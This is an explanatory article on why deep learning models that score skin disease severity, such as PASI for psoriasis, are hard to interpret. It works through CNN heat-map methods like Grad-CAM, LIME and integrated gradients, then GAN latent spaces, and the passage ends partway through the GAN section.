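# Why deep learning models for skin assessment are hard to interpret, and what this means for clinicians who check their scores

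## Skin images, severity scores and what it means to explain a model

Deep learning models for skin assessment are computer programs that take an image of the skin and return a diagnosis or a score for how severe a disease is. Developers train them on thousands of images with the right answers attached, instead of writing the rules by hand. An automated procedure adjusts the model's internal values, often millions of them, until its outputs come close to those answers. The resulting model can be accurate, but its internal values are not labeled with medical terms, and a clinician has no direct way to find out why one patient scored 8 and another 12. The field that tries to supply these reasons is called interpretability or explainable AI.

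Suppose a dermatologist receives photographs that a patient with psoriasis took at home, along with a machine's PASI score of 10.4. Psoriasis is a chronic inflammatory disease that covers parts of the skin with red, scaly, thickened plaques. The Psoriasis Area and Severity Index (PASI) rates its severity from 0 to 72. The dermatologist must sign the score or correct it. *PASI calculation and body diagram*, an official Services Australia form for patients with severe psoriasis, has a space for a signature beside the date of assessment.

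Software that produces such scores has already reached patients. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence–Based Psoriasis Severity Assessment*, describe SkinTeller, an app on the Chinese platform WeChat that computes PASI from photographs. By the time they wrote, users had run it 3,369 times for 1,497 patients from 18 hospitals. *Artificial intelligence (AI)-powered imaging for objective psoriasis severity assessment at home* reports a 16-week randomised trial of smartphone imaging for tracking plaques under treatment.

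A difference of a few tenths of a point in PASI can decide what treatment a patient gets. NICE, which advises the health service in England on which drugs to fund, recommends the psoriasis drug bimekizumab only if PASI is 10 or more, a quality-of-life questionnaire also shows a heavy burden, and other systemic treatments have failed or are unsuitable. NICE also recommends stopping the drug at 16 weeks unless PASI has fallen by 75%, or by 50% with a five-point improvement on the questionnaire. NHS North East London's *Psoriasis HCD pathway NEL V1.5* (2026) sets the same PASI threshold and the same 75% rule for hospitals in its area. Under the 75% rule, a patient who starts at 10.4 must fall to 2.6, so an error in the starting score also changes the target.

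### Two kinds of image, two tasks

The images in this case are clinical photographs, which anyone can take with an ordinary camera. They show where on the body a disease sits and how far it spreads. For a single suspicious mole, dermatologists often want a dermoscopic image, taken through a magnifying instrument called a dermatoscope that makes structures below the skin surface visible. *Image-Based Artificial Intelligence in Psoriasis Assessment* (Goessinger, Gottfrois and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from the scalp, where psoriasis and seborrhoeic dermatitis can look alike to the naked eye. Under the dermatoscope, ring-shaped and hairpin-shaped blood vessels point to psoriasis, while unstructured white areas and atypical vessels suggest seborrhoeic dermatitis. Dermoscopic images also tend to be more uniform than clinical photographs, in which the lighting, angle and background vary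 with the photographer. A model may respond to any of these.

A clinical photograph also leaves out some information. It shows thickness only through shadow and texture, whereas a clinician in the room can feel it. Hair and underwear hide part of the skin. On dark skin, inflammation may look violet or brown instead of red, and Goessinger and colleagues warn that a model trained mostly on images of light-skinned patients may score dark-skinned patients too low. Human raters face the same difficulty, and NICE tells clinicians to consider how skin colour could affect the PASI score and to adjust for it.

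Models do two jobs with these images. They either name a lesion, by returning a probability for each of several diagnoses such as melanoma and harmless mole, or score the severity of a disease the clinician has already identified. When a surgeon removes a mole, a pathologist can examine it under the microscope, and the finding usually shows whether the model's diagnosis was right. Severity has no such test. Goessinger and colleagues point out that psoriasis lacks established biomarkers, so clinicians rely on visual scales and often disagree on the scores. The "correct" scores in the training data are therefore human ratings too. For SkinTeller, three clinicians with more than ten years' experience rated the images independently, and the developers treated the average as the correct score. If the dermatologist in the example thinks 10.4 is two points too high, no laboratory test can confirm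 it.

### How PASI turns sixteen ratings into one number

The calculation treats the body as four regions: head, arms, trunk and legs. In each region the rater gives redness, thickness and scaling a score from 0 (none) to 4 (very severe). As Oakley (2009) explains in a guide to PASI on the website DermNet, these ratings describe a representative area of psoriasis that the rater picks out in the region. The rater then estimates how much of the region's skin the disease affects and converts the percentage into an area score: 0 for none, 1 for 1–9%, 2 for 10–29%, 3 for 30–49%, 4 for 50–69%, 5 for 70–89% and 6 for 90–100%. The rest is arithmetic:

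Regional value = (redness + thickness + scaling) × area score

PASI = 0.1 × head + 0.2 × arms + 0.3 × trunk + 0.4 × legs

The weights stand for each region's share of the body surface. With every rating at its maximum, each region has the value 12 × 6 = 72, and so does the total. The score of 10.4 could arise like this:

| Region | Redness | Thickness | Scaling | Sum | Skin affected | Area score | Weight | Contribution |
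|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head | 2 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 5% | 1 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Arms | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 | 15% | 2 | 0.2 | 2.4 |
| Trunk | 3 | 2 | 1 | 6 | 28% | 2 | 0.3 | 3.6 |
| Legs | 2 | 2 | 1 | 5 | 20% | 2 | 0.4 | 4.0 |
| **PASI** | | | | | | | | **10.4** |

Now let the dermatologist disagree about one rating. If the redness on the trunk is a 2 and not a 3, the trunk contributes 3.0 and the total falls to 9.8, which is below the threshold for the drug. If the redness stands but the plaques cover 30% of the trunk instead of 28%, the area score jumps from 2 to 3 and the total rises to 12.2. A growth from 10% to 28% would have changed nothing, because both figures lie in the same band. (Some researchers have proposed a variant, PrecisePASI, that uses the actual percentage.)

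The effect of a one-step change in a score depends on the body region and its other scores. One step in redness, thickness or scaling changes the total by the region's weight times its area score, which is 0.1 for a lightly affected head and 2.4 for legs that psoriasis covers entirely. One step in the area score can change the total by as much as 4.8. Huang and colleagues attribute their model's larger errors in severe disease to this multiplication.

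How much the dermatologist can check also depends on which values in the table the software reports. SkinTeller's model predicts the subscores, which are the separate ratings for redness, thickness, scaling and area in each body part. The commercial program PASIscan also proposes values for all of them, and the physician can change each one before the program computes the total. A rival system, VECTRA WB360, measures only the area and leaves the other ratings to the physician. The model in *PSO-Net* (2025), trained on photographs that patients took at home, computes a single value per region and no subscores. In the example, the trunk's value is 12. Five combinations of severity and area produce a 12, from the worst possible plaques on less than a tenth of the trunk (12 × 1) to faint disease over nearly all of it (2 × 6). A clinician who receives only the 12 can't tell which combination it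 corresponds to.

Subscores make a severity score easier to check, but they don't fully explain it. A dermatologist can compare a score of 3 for redness on the trunk with the photograph and disagree, but the score doesn't show what it was based on. It may reflect the colour of the plaques or the warm light of a lamp in the patient's bathroom.

### Eczema and acne

Scales for other skin diseases differ in what they require from the image, the rater and the patient. The Eczema Area and Severity Index (EASI) resembles PASI, with the same area bands and the same range of 0 to 72. Oakley, in *What is an EASI score?*, lists four signs instead of three: redness, thickness, scratch marks and lichenification, the leathery thickening of skin after long rubbing. Raters score each sign from 0 to 3, with half points allowed, and ignore scaling. Because redness is hard to judge on dark skin, Oakley advises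 raising the redness score by one level when in doubt. A model trained on scores with this correction also learns the correction, but its output would not show this.

SCORAD, an older eczema scale, is calculated as A/5 + 7B/2 + C (Oakley, 2009). A is the percentage of the body affected. B is the sum of a clinician's ratings of six signs, each from 0 to 3. C is the sum of the patient's ratings of itch and sleep loss, each from 0 to 10. The maximum is 20 + 63 + 20 = 103. Photographs don't show the last 20 points, so software that scores images must get them from the patient or leave them out.

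Acne has no agreed scale. The FDA's *Acne Vulgaris* (2018), the American drug regulator's guidance for trials, recommends two measures: a global grade of about five steps, from clear to severe, and separate counts of inflammatory and non-inflammatory lesions. The grade definitions should not include lesion numbers, because the grade is meant to be an overall judgement. Other scales are based on the lesion count. *Artificial Intelligence in the Assessment and Grading of Acne Vulgaris* (Traini, Palmisano and colleagues, 2025) describes the Hayashi scale, on which 6 to 20 inflamed spots on one side of the face mean moderate acne and 21 to 50 mean severe acne. Counting is slow for a person, but if the software marks each spot, a clinician can check a machine's count more easily than a global grade, which has no individual marks to verify.

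### Three kinds of network

Most of these models are convolutional neural networks (CNNs). CNNs are, for example, the main type of model in the 29 acne studies that Traini and colleagues reviewed. A CNN passes small filters over the image to detect edges and textures, then condenses the results layer by layer and combines them into a diagnosis or score. Because the filters are set by training, nobody chooses what they respond to.

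A generative adversarial network (GAN) consists of two networks trained against each other. A generator produces artificial images while a discriminator learns to distinguish them from real photographs, and the generator improves until its images are hard to tell from real ones. In skin research, GANs often supply images for other models. One of the acne studies used synthetic images from a GAN trained on real facial photographs.

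Transformers cut an image into patches and use an operation called self-attention to compute how strongly each patch should influence the processing of every other patch. They also underlie the large language models behind chatbots, many of which now accept photographs. In 2026, *Evaluation of multimodal large language models for psoriasis diagnosis, severity grading* reported that ChatGPT-5 distinguished psoriasis from similar-looking diseases with 93.1% accuracy on 303 clinical photographs. When it correctly recognised psoriasis, its overall severity grade matched the dermatologists' grade in 93.3% of cases. So a clinician may now see a severity grade from a general-purpose program that was not built to assess skin.

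### What counts as an explanation

Researchers usually try to explain a model after training it, by applying a separate method to it. The most familiar form of these post hoc explanations is the heat map, a coloured overlay on the image regions that, according to the method, influenced the output. Grad-CAM is a common way to compute one. A model can instead be interpretable by design. It might first predict features that dermatologists have names for, such as streaks or a blue-whitish veil in a mole, and then compute the diagnosis from those features alone.

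Post hoc methods dominate the field. Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2024), in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, cite a 2022 review of 29 studies on dermoscopic images, in which 27 used post hoc methods and only two used models interpretable by design. They suspect that interpretable models are rarer because experts have to label the named features in the training images and the restricted design often lowers accuracy, whereas post hoc methods are available in software libraries. The loss of accuracy may be avoidable, since Allen, Yawson and colleagues (2024), in *Human-centered AI as a framework guiding the development of image-based diagnostic tools*, found two models interpretable by design that diagnosed about as well as ordinary classifiers. Experts would still have to label hundreds of images for each project.

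Explanations also differ in scope. A local explanation concerns one image, such as why this patient's trunk scored 12. A global explanation describes the model's behaviour over a whole class or dataset, for example that surgical pen marks tend to raise the model's predicted probability of melanoma. These marks are a spurious cue, a feature that is correlated with the diagnosis in the training data but has no medical bearing on it. The global finding is a good reason to repair the model, but a dermatologist cannot tell from it whether a pen mark affected a particular patient's result.

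The distinction between faithfulness and plausibility causes the most trouble. An explanation is faithful if it reflects what the model computed, and plausible if it convinces the person viewing it. Chanda and colleagues describe how the two can differ. A heat map marks the lower left of a mole that the model has classified as melanoma. The dermatologist looks there, finds a suspicious structure and concludes that the model responded to it. But the map shows only a location. If the edge of a ruler is also in that corner, the model may have responded to the ruler instead, and the dermatologist is likely to settle on the explanation that makes medical sense. Chanda and colleagues call the missing step from location to feature the interpretability gap, and say it invites confirmation bias.

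Many evaluations measure only plausibility. In one study that Allen and colleagues review, researchers compared five heat-map methods by how well the highlighted regions overlapped with areas that two dermatologists had marked as clinically relevant. Grad-CAM performed best, and the dermatologists also preferred it and one of its variants. Good overlap means that the map resembles what a dermatologist would have drawn, but it is weak evidence about what the model relied on. If a model relied on a ruler in the image, an accurate map would highlight the ruler and score badly on overlap, even though this is exactly what a clinician needs to see.

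Researchers disagree about whether clinicians need explanations at all. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin rejects post hoc methods for high-stakes decisions because they leave the user to guess why a region mattered, and she argues for models that are interpretable by design. Ghassemi and colleagues, whose position Chanda and colleagues summarise, would rather rely on thorough validation across enough patients and places. Chanda and colleagues accept the need for testing but argue that clinicians must also be able to judge the individual case. Their argument is stronger when a severity score is near a threshold. A validation study can show that a model is usually within two points of the experts, but a dermatologist who sees a score of 10.4 still has to decide whether to trust it for that patient.

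The right explanation depends on who wants it. Developers look for faults that recur across thousands of images, so global explanations are useful to them, even in technical form. Clinicians need local explanations in terms they already use. Allen and colleagues report that the developers of CheXplain, a program for chest X-rays, worked with physicians on its design and found that the physicians paid attention to the program's reasoning only where it bore on a diagnosis they were already considering. A patient may mostly want to know why the drug will stop, which a heat map explains poorly.

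Researchers have studied these problems in several ways. Technical tests of heat maps can show whether a map follows the model's computation or only looks right. Experimenters can alter an image, for instance by erasing a ruler, to find out whether that feature changes the output, at least for the images they try. When a model works through named features, researchers can compare each feature with an expert's label. Agreement studies measure how close automated severity scores come to clinicians' scores, but not the reasons for those scores. Only experiments with human readers can establish whether an explanation helps people catch a model's mistakes. To learn how much checking takes place when photographs are poor and the clinic is busy, researchers need reports from clinics.

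## Why convolutional networks are hard to explain

A convolutional network's output is hard to explain, even though a developer can print every number inside the network, including the intermediate results for one patient's photograph. Few of those numbers stand for anything a dermatologist has a name for, and the most familiar explanation method adds thousands of them together before it shows a result.

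### From an image to a score

ResNet-50, for example, is a widely used CNN with 50 layers. *Web-Based Multimodal Deep Learning Platform with XRAI Explainability* (2025) describes a version trained on HAM10000, a public collection of 10,015 dermoscopic images, to distinguish seven kinds of skin lesion. This version has 24.7 million adjustable values. Each image enters the network at 224 × 224 pixels, and each pixel has one number each for red, green and blue, so the calculation starts from 150,528 numbers.

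A filter in the first layer is a small grid of weights. In ResNet-50 it covers 7 × 7 pixels in all three colours, which makes 147 weights. The network multiplies each weight by the pixel value beneath it and adds up the products to get the filter's response at that position. It repeats this calculation at positions across the whole image. The responses form a feature map, a grid of values that are high wherever the pixels resemble the filter's pattern. Each filter has its own output channel, which holds the feature map for a particular image. The first layer of ResNet-50 has 64 channels.

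After this step, the network replaces every negative response with zero, an operation called ReLU. Many networks then apply max pooling, which keeps only the highest response in each small neighbourhood. The next layer's filters work on these feature maps instead of colours, and the cycle repeats. In ResNet-50, the maps shrink by half five times, from 224 positions on a side to 7, while the number of channels grows to 2,048.

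At the end, the network replaces each 7 × 7 map with its average, which leaves 2,048 numbers for the whole image. The standard ResNet-50 computes a weighted sum of these numbers for each diagnosis and converts the sums into probabilities. A severity model can use such a sum directly, for example as a redness score. The 2025 platform appends 32 numbers computed from the patient's age, sex and lesion site to the 2,048, then passes them all through three more layers.

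Convolutional networks lose information as they process an image. A filter's response is a single number, and different patterns can produce the same one. A strong colour difference across a blurred edge may give the same response as a weak difference across a sharp edge, so colour and shape are already mixed in the first layer. The final averaging also loses information. If a channel responds to inflamed skin, one position with the value 49 and 48 with the value 0 have the same average as 49 positions with the value 1. The channel's average therefore cannot distinguish a small, intensely red patch from faint redness over the whole picture. In PASI, that is the difference between severity and area. Other channels may preserve this difference, but a clinician cannot tell which ones do.

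### Channels without names

Because training sets the filters, researchers have to work out afterwards what a channel responds to, usually by collecting the images that give it high values. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, did this for a network trained on everyday photographs and traced the strongest responses back to the pixels that caused them. Channels in the second layer responded to corners and to combinations of edge and colour, those in the third to textures such as mesh, and those in the fifth to whole objects. One fifth-layer channel had high values for photographs that seemed to have nothing in common, and the tracing showed that it responded to the grass in the background, not to the objects in the foreground.

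In *Visualizing Convolutional Neural Networks to Improve Decision Support for Skin Lesion Classification*, Van Molle, De Strooper and colleagues (2018) trained a small network on 12,838 dermoscopic images to separate benign from malignant lesions. They laid each feature map over the image as a green tint and looked for anything a dermatologist would recognise. Some maps matched clinical features. One highlighted the bottom border of a lesion, another the left border, and others dark areas within the lesion or pale skin around it. But they also found maps that highlighted hair, reflections, gel and rulers, and they found none that precisely marked globules, dots or blood vessels, which dermatologists look for under the dermatoscope.

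This network was weak, with an AUC of only 0.75 (guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1), and a better model might have had the missing features. A larger problem, as Van Molle and colleagues point out, is that a channel can respond to rulers without rulers affecting the diagnosis, since later layers may give that channel almost no weight. Naming channels by eye also becomes laborious in larger models. This network's last convolutional layer had 64 channels, while ResNet-50's has 2,048.

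Some channels, called "polysemantic", cannot be given a single name because they respond to several unrelated things. Hesse, Fischer and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Polysemantic Channels in Convolutional Neural Networks*, give the example of channel 1660 in a ResNet-50 trained on everyday photographs, which responds strongly to both digital clocks and cauliflowers. One likely cause is that the network learns more concepts than it has channels, so it stores two in the same channel and tends to pair concepts that rarely appear together, since these seldom interfere. In the same way, a skin network could hypothetically have one channel that responds to both fine scale and bubbles in the dermatoscope gel. A high value in that channel would be ambiguous even to someone who had studied it.

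Hesse and colleagues also found a way to separate the meanings. They compared which channels in the preceding layer contributed to channel 1660 for clocks and for cauliflowers, found that the two patterns differed, and divided the incoming connections between two new channels. A third channel corrects for whatever both share, so the network's output stays the same. Across all the polysemantic channels they split, one new channel in each pair had on average 114% of the original response to its own concept and −9% of the original response to the other. The second had 125% and −21%. The method would be more limited for skin, because it detects a double meaning only when the two meanings belong to different classes in the training data, and HAM10000 has seven classes while the everyday photographs had a thousand. Two features that both occur in melanoma could still share a channel without the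 method detecting it. Someone would also still have to name the concept each new channel responds to.

Channels are most polysemantic near the output, in the stage that heat maps normally use. *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions* (2025) reports that the median channel in a network's last stage was more polysemantic than three quarters of the channels in the stage before.

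Researchers can also find out what kind of feature a network depends on without naming any channel. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) suppressed shape, texture or colour in images and found that CNNs for everyday photographs depend mostly on local shape, rather than on texture as many had believed. Models for medical images depended more on colour. However, this is a global explanation, and the heat maps that clinicians usually get for a single patient are poorly suited to showing the role of colour.

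### How Grad-CAM computes a heat map

Grad-CAM sidesteps the naming problem. It leaves the channels unnamed and computes only where in the image they contributed to the output. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, start from the feature maps of the last convolutional layer. For each position in each map they compute the gradient of the score, which is how steeply the score would rise if the value at that position increased slightly. The average gradient over a map becomes the map's weight:

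αₖ = (1/Z) × Σ ∂y/∂Aₖ(i, j)

Here y is the score, Aₖ(i, j) is the value of map k in row i and column j, and Z is the number of positions. A positive weight means that, on average, higher values in the map raise the score. The method then multiplies each map by its weight, adds up the results position by position and replaces negative totals with zero:

Heat map = ReLU(α₁A₁ + α₂A₂ + … )

Suppose a network that scores melanoma has only two feature maps, each with 2 × 2 positions. Map A is [[1, 0], [0, 2]] and has a weight of 0.5. Map B is [[0, 3], [1, 0]] and has a weight of −0.2, so it lowers the melanoma score.

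| Position | Map A × 0.5 | Map B × −0.2 | Sum | Heat map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Top right | 0 | −0.6 | −0.6 | 0 |
| Bottom left | 0 | −0.2 | −0.2 | 0 |
| Bottom right | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The heat map is [[0.5, 0], [0, 1]], which leaves out the evidence against melanoma. In a network that ends like the standard ResNet-50, the four sums add up to the score, apart from a constant. Here they come to 1.5 for melanoma and 0.8 against, a net of 0.7. A dermatologist sees only the 1.5 and can't tell from the map that the top right corner counted against melanoma, because it looks the same as skin that had no effect.

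Selvaraju and colleagues dropped the negative values because they were working with everyday photographs, in which negative regions are likely to belong to other objects. If a picture contains a cat and a dog, a map for "cat" should leave out the dog. In a mole, however, the features that suggest melanoma and those that count against it belong to the same object, and a dermatologist weighs them against each other.

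As a remedy, the same paper proposes reversing the sign of the gradients to draw a second map, which shows the evidence against the class. In the example, this second map would be [[0, 0.6], [0.2, 0]]. But this works only if the evidence for and against the class lies in different places. If map A contributed 0.6 and map B −0.6 at the same position, the sum would be zero and both heat maps would be blank there, although the position held some of the strongest evidence in the image.

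Draelos and Carin (2020) show in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks* that averaging the gradients can cause another error in networks that have a separate final weight for every position in a feature map. Suppose the gradients for map A are [[2, 0], [0, 0]]. Their average is 0.5, as before, so Grad-CAM again gives [[0.5, 0], [0, 1]] and marks the bottom right corner most strongly. But the gradient in that corner is zero, and the value there contributed nothing to the score. Draelos and Carin propose HiResCAM, which multiplies each value by its own gradient and correctly gives [[2, 0], [0, 0]].

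This error does not occur with ResNet-50, which averages each feature map before computing the score. The gradient is therefore the same at every position in a feature map, and Grad-CAM and HiResCAM produce identical heat maps. To judge how far to trust a heat map, a clinician would need to know how the network's final layers compute the score, and few products are likely to show that beside the image.

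The heat map is also coarse. For a 224-pixel image, the last feature maps of ResNet-50 have 7 × 7 positions, so each cell of the heat map covers 32 × 32 pixels. If a trunk 50 cm wide fills the width of the photograph, each cell covers a square of skin about 7 cm wide, which is larger than many plaques and far wider than a hair or a ruler tick. The software enlarges the 49 cells to the size of the photograph and blends the colours between them, and the smooth contours make the map look more precise than it is. The cell boundaries are also approximate, because each value in the last layer depends on a much wider area of the image than the 32 × 32 pixels beneath it.

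Software also usually rescales the values to run from 0 to 1, so multiplying every number in the example by ten would not change the picture. A bright red region is therefore the strongest in its own image, but it may still have contributed little.

### Why skin is a hard case for heat maps

The last layer of ResNet-50 has 2,048 channels, each a map of 49 positions, for a total of 100,352 numbers. Grad-CAM reduces these to 49 by adding across the channels. The differences between channels contain what the network has computed about the kind of feature present, and the addition removes them. This hardly matters for a photograph of a cat and a dog, because a viewer who knows the location can see which animal is there.

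Several skin features usually share one location. A psoriasis plaque is red, thick and scaly in the same place, so a heat map that marks the plaque is equally consistent with a score for redness, thickness or scaling. Other features have no definite location. Asymmetry is a relation between two halves of a mole, uneven pigment is a property of the whole lesion, and a colour cast from a warm lamp affects every pixel. Redness also does not stand out clearly from its surroundings. When the developers of the 2025 platform sampled 1,996 images from HAM10000, the average pixel had a red value of 0.76 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.54 for green and 0.57 for blue.

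In *Are Explanations Helpful?*, Paccotacya-Yanque, Bissoto and Avila (2024) found that heat maps for a network that separates melanoma from benign lesions had the interpretability gap that Chanda and colleagues describe. They concluded that a map covering the lesion amounts to saying that the model predicted melanoma because there was a lesion. In *Beyond Heatmaps*, Hossain, Amirli and colleagues (2026) add that a heat map also doesn't show how much each feature counts.

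People then have to infer which visual features the model used. *A Deep Learning Approach for Automated Skin Lesion Diagnosis with Explainable AI* (Haque, Islam and colleagues, 2026) presents Grad-CAM and pixel-level maps as a way to find the visual characteristics behind a classification. The 2025 platform uses XRAI, which marks connected regions, and its developers interpret these as irregular pigmentation in melanoma and ulcerated borders in basal cell carcinoma. These readings may be right, but they are open to confirmation bias. *What evidence does deep learning model use to classify Skin Lesions?* (2018) is more cautious about a map that marked the boundary of a harmless mole, suggesting only that the mole's size might be the evidence. The evidence could equally be the regularity of the outline or the contrast with the surrounding skin. To find out, someone has to change one of these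 features and observe the output.

A sharper map narrows the location but does not solve this problem. In *Improving Interpretability in Medical Imaging Diagnosis using Adversarial Training*, Margeloiu, Simidjievski and colleagues (2020) trained a network on images with small changes designed to mislead it. Pixel-level maps for this network were less noisy than those for an ordinary one and followed colour variation within melanomas. However, the researchers judged this by eye, and in other images the maps marked hairs or dark regions that the researchers regarded as artefacts. The clearer maps also describe only the network trained this way, so they do not help a clinic that already uses an ordinary one.

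### Occlusion, LIME and integrated gradients

Three other common methods start from the image instead of the last feature maps. Each compares the real image with versions that have something missing, so each needs a rule for what "missing" looks like. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) discusses how every such rule brings in its own assumptions. For skin, the natural comparison would be the same patient's skin without the disease, but nobody has a picture of that.

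In occlusion, part of an image is covered to see how the network's output changes. Zeiler and Fergus slid a grey square across the image and recorded the probability of the correct answer at each position. When the square covered the face of a Pomeranian, the probability of "Pomeranian" fell sharply, and if a ball remained visible, the network predicted "tennis ball". The square is meant to remove information, but on skin it also adds a sharp-edged object unlike anything in the training images, which may itself change the output. Occlusion also tests only one place at a time. If either of two plaques is enough to produce a high score, covering one changes little, so both appear unimportant. Selvaraju and colleagues compared Grad-CAM with occlusion on 2,510 everyday photographs and found a rank correlation of only 0.254, where 1 is perfect agreement, though this was higher than for the older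 methods they tested.

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which removes several parts of an image at once. It divides the image into patches of similar pixels, called superpixels, and greys out random combinations of them. *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models* (2019) gives the usual settings as 50 superpixels and 1,000 altered images. LIME then fits a simple formula to the model's outputs, giving more weight to altered images that resemble the original. In this formula, each visible superpixel adds or subtracts a fixed amount. The method assumes that the superpixels act independently, at least for images close to the original, and that they correspond to something meaningful. Both assumptions are harder to meet with skin. According to *LIMEcraft* (2021), the software that draws the superpixels favours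 sharp boundaries and is sensitive to noise, whereas inflamed skin often fades gradually into normal skin. *Why Should I Trust You?* also notes that LIME cannot explain a model that classifies sepia-toned photographs as "retro". The tone is in every superpixel, so no combination of them isolates it. Yellowish bathroom light in a photograph of psoriasis causes the same problem.

Integrated gradients replaces the grey patches with a gradual transition. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, choose a baseline image, usually a completely black one, and blend it step by step into the real image. They compute the gradient for every pixel at each step, average it along the way, and multiply by the difference between the pixel's real value and its baseline value:

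Attribution of pixel i = (xᵢ − bᵢ) × average gradient between b and x

The averaging solves a problem with plain gradients. Suppose a redness score rises with a pixel value until the value reaches 1 and then stays flat. The gradient is zero at a value of 2, so the pixel seems irrelevant even though it raised the score from 0 to 1. The average gradient over the path from 0 to 2 is 0.5, and 2 × 0.5 gives the correct attribution of 1. The method also satisfies completeness, which means that the attributions of all pixels add up to the difference between the output for the real image and the output for the baseline.

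The method's weak point is its baseline. If a pixel is black in both the photograph and the baseline, the difference is zero and so is the attribution, however the model uses that pixel. *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors* (2019) points out that the same happens with a baseline of any other single colour. A black baseline is a problem for melanoma because dark pigment is one of the warning signs, so Margeloiu and colleagues used a different one. *Deep Transfer Learning for Automated Diagnosis of Skin Lesions from Photographs* (2020) used black and reported that its models concentrated on the edges of lesions, which the researchers found reassuring because melanomas often have uneven edges. But the dark centre of a lesion is close to black, so it tends to receive less attribution, and Sundararajan and colleagues themselves remark that a black baseline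 may give cleaner pictures of edges. Some of the emphasis on edges may therefore come from the method rather than the model.

Sundararajan and colleagues also acknowledge that their method, integrated gradients, does not describe how features interact. In PASI, for example, a trunk value of 12 can come from severe plaques on a small area (12 × 1) or faint disease over nearly the whole trunk (2 × 6). Starting from a baseline of zero, integrated gradients always divides a product of two numbers equally between them, so it attributes 6 points to severity and 6 to area in both cases. The dermatologist can't use these explanations to tell the two patients apart, even though both are complete and correctly computed.

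## Why generative adversarial networks are hard to explain

A GAN usually affects a severity score indirectly. Developers use the GAN to make skin images, train a scoring model on them, and release only the scoring model. A clinician who checks a score never sees the generated images. The developers see them but have no simple way to find out what the GAN has learned about skin.

### Uses in dermatology

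Many GANs generate training images of diseases for which photographs are scarce. *DermGAN* (Ghorbani, Natarajan and colleagues, 2019) used 49,920 clinical photographs of 26 common skin conditions, including fewer than 200 of melanoma. Its generator turns a simple coloured map into a photograph. The map's background colour encodes the skin tone, and a rectangle encodes the disease and its position, so developers can generate the same disease on light or dark skin. After the researchers added 20,000 generated images to a classifier's training data, its F1 score for melanoma rose from 0.15 to 0.28. F1 combines the share of melanomas the model finds with the share of its melanoma diagnoses that are correct. The F1 score for ordinary moles fell by 0.11, and overall accuracy hardly changed.

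Other GANs translate a real image into a different one. In a CycleGAN, one generator turns healthy images into diseased ones and a second turns them back. Training penalises any difference between the original and the restored image, which discourages changes unrelated to the disease. *GANterfactual* (Mertes, Huber and colleagues, 2022) adapted this method to chest X-rays to explain a classifier. *A Generative AI Approach for Reducing Skin Tone Bias* (2026) describes a related technique, style transfer, which recolours photographs of lesions on light skin so that the skin looks darker.

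GANs can also simulate milder or worse disease. Scott, Grant-Jacob and colleagues (2025), in *Modifying the severity and appearance of psoriasis using deep learning*, trained a GAN on 375 photographs of 21 patients and used it to make generated plaques fade gradually, as they might under treatment. Some developers train severity models on generated images. In a 2024 study listed by Traini and colleagues, Zein and colleagues generated images of mild, moderate and severe acne and used them to train a classifier.

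It is uncertain whether generated images improve a model. In *GAN-Based Data Augmentation and Anonymization for Skin-Lesion Analysis*, Bissoto, Valle and Avila (2021) tried four GANs and repeated each experiment ten times. The generated images did not reliably improve melanoma diagnosis on dermoscopic images, and they helped on only one of two collections of clinical photographs.

### The training objective

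Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, introduced GANs in 2014 with this objective:

min over G, max over D: V(D, G) = E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(G(z)))]

Here x is a real image, z is a list of random numbers, and G(z) is the image that the generator computes from them. D is the discriminator's estimate of the probability that an image is real. E is the average over real images in the first term and over random lists in the second. The first term is high when D is high for real images, and the second is high when D is low for generated ones. Training alternates between adjusting the discriminator to raise V and adjusting the generator to lower it.

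Suppose the discriminator gives real images 0.9 and generated images 0.2. Then V = log 0.9 + log 0.8 = −0.33. If the generator improves until its images get 0.5, V falls to log 0.9 + log 0.5 = −0.80. In the ideal case, when generated images have exactly the same distribution as real ones, the best possible discriminator gives every image 0.5, and V reaches its minimum of −log 4, about −1.39. Goodfellow and colleagues prove this for networks of unlimited capacity and acknowledge that the proof does not cover the networks used in practice.

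The adversarial training objective rewards the generator for any image that the discriminator classifies as real, whatever internal rules produced it. The objective has no term for redness, scaling or disease.

A GAN also has no explicit formula for the probability of an image. A developer can generate a million plaques but cannot look up how likely the generator is to produce one like a particular patient's. The discriminator's output does not supply this number. For a perfect discriminator it would be

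D(x) = p_real(x) / (p_real(x) + p_generated(x))

A perfect discriminator would give a score of 0.25 to an appearance that makes up 2% of the real images and 6% of the generated ones, and the same score to one that makes up 10% and 30%. Trained discriminators are also far from perfect. *Synthetic Melanoma Image Generation and Evaluation Using Generative Adversarial Networks* (Lin, Shen and colleagues, 2026) compared four GANs for making dermoscopic images of melanoma. The discriminator of the best one classified 65% of real melanomas as fake.

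### Random numbers without names

The psoriasis GAN of Scott and colleagues starts from 512 random numbers. None of them stands for redness or plaque size, because nothing in training ties each number to a single feature. The axes are also arbitrary, because the random inputs are spread equally in all directions. A developer could rotate the input space, adjust the first layer to match, and get the same range of images, but each coordinate would then have a different meaning.

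Researchers therefore look for directions in this space instead of single coordinates. Shen, Gu and colleagues (2019), in *Interpreting the Latent Space of GANs for Semantic Face Editing*, did this for faces. They modelled an attribute such as age as

Attribute score = λ × (n · z)

where n is a direction of length 1 and λ is a positive constant. Moving z along n makes the face look older. But it also changes every other attribute whose direction is not at right angles to n, and in their GANs the faces tended to acquire glasses as they aged. Such a space is called entangled.

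If redness has the direction (1, 0), scaling has the direction (0.6, 0.8), and λ is 1 for both, then one step towards more redness also raises scaling by 0.6. A developer who wanted only to make a plaque redder would also make it scalier.

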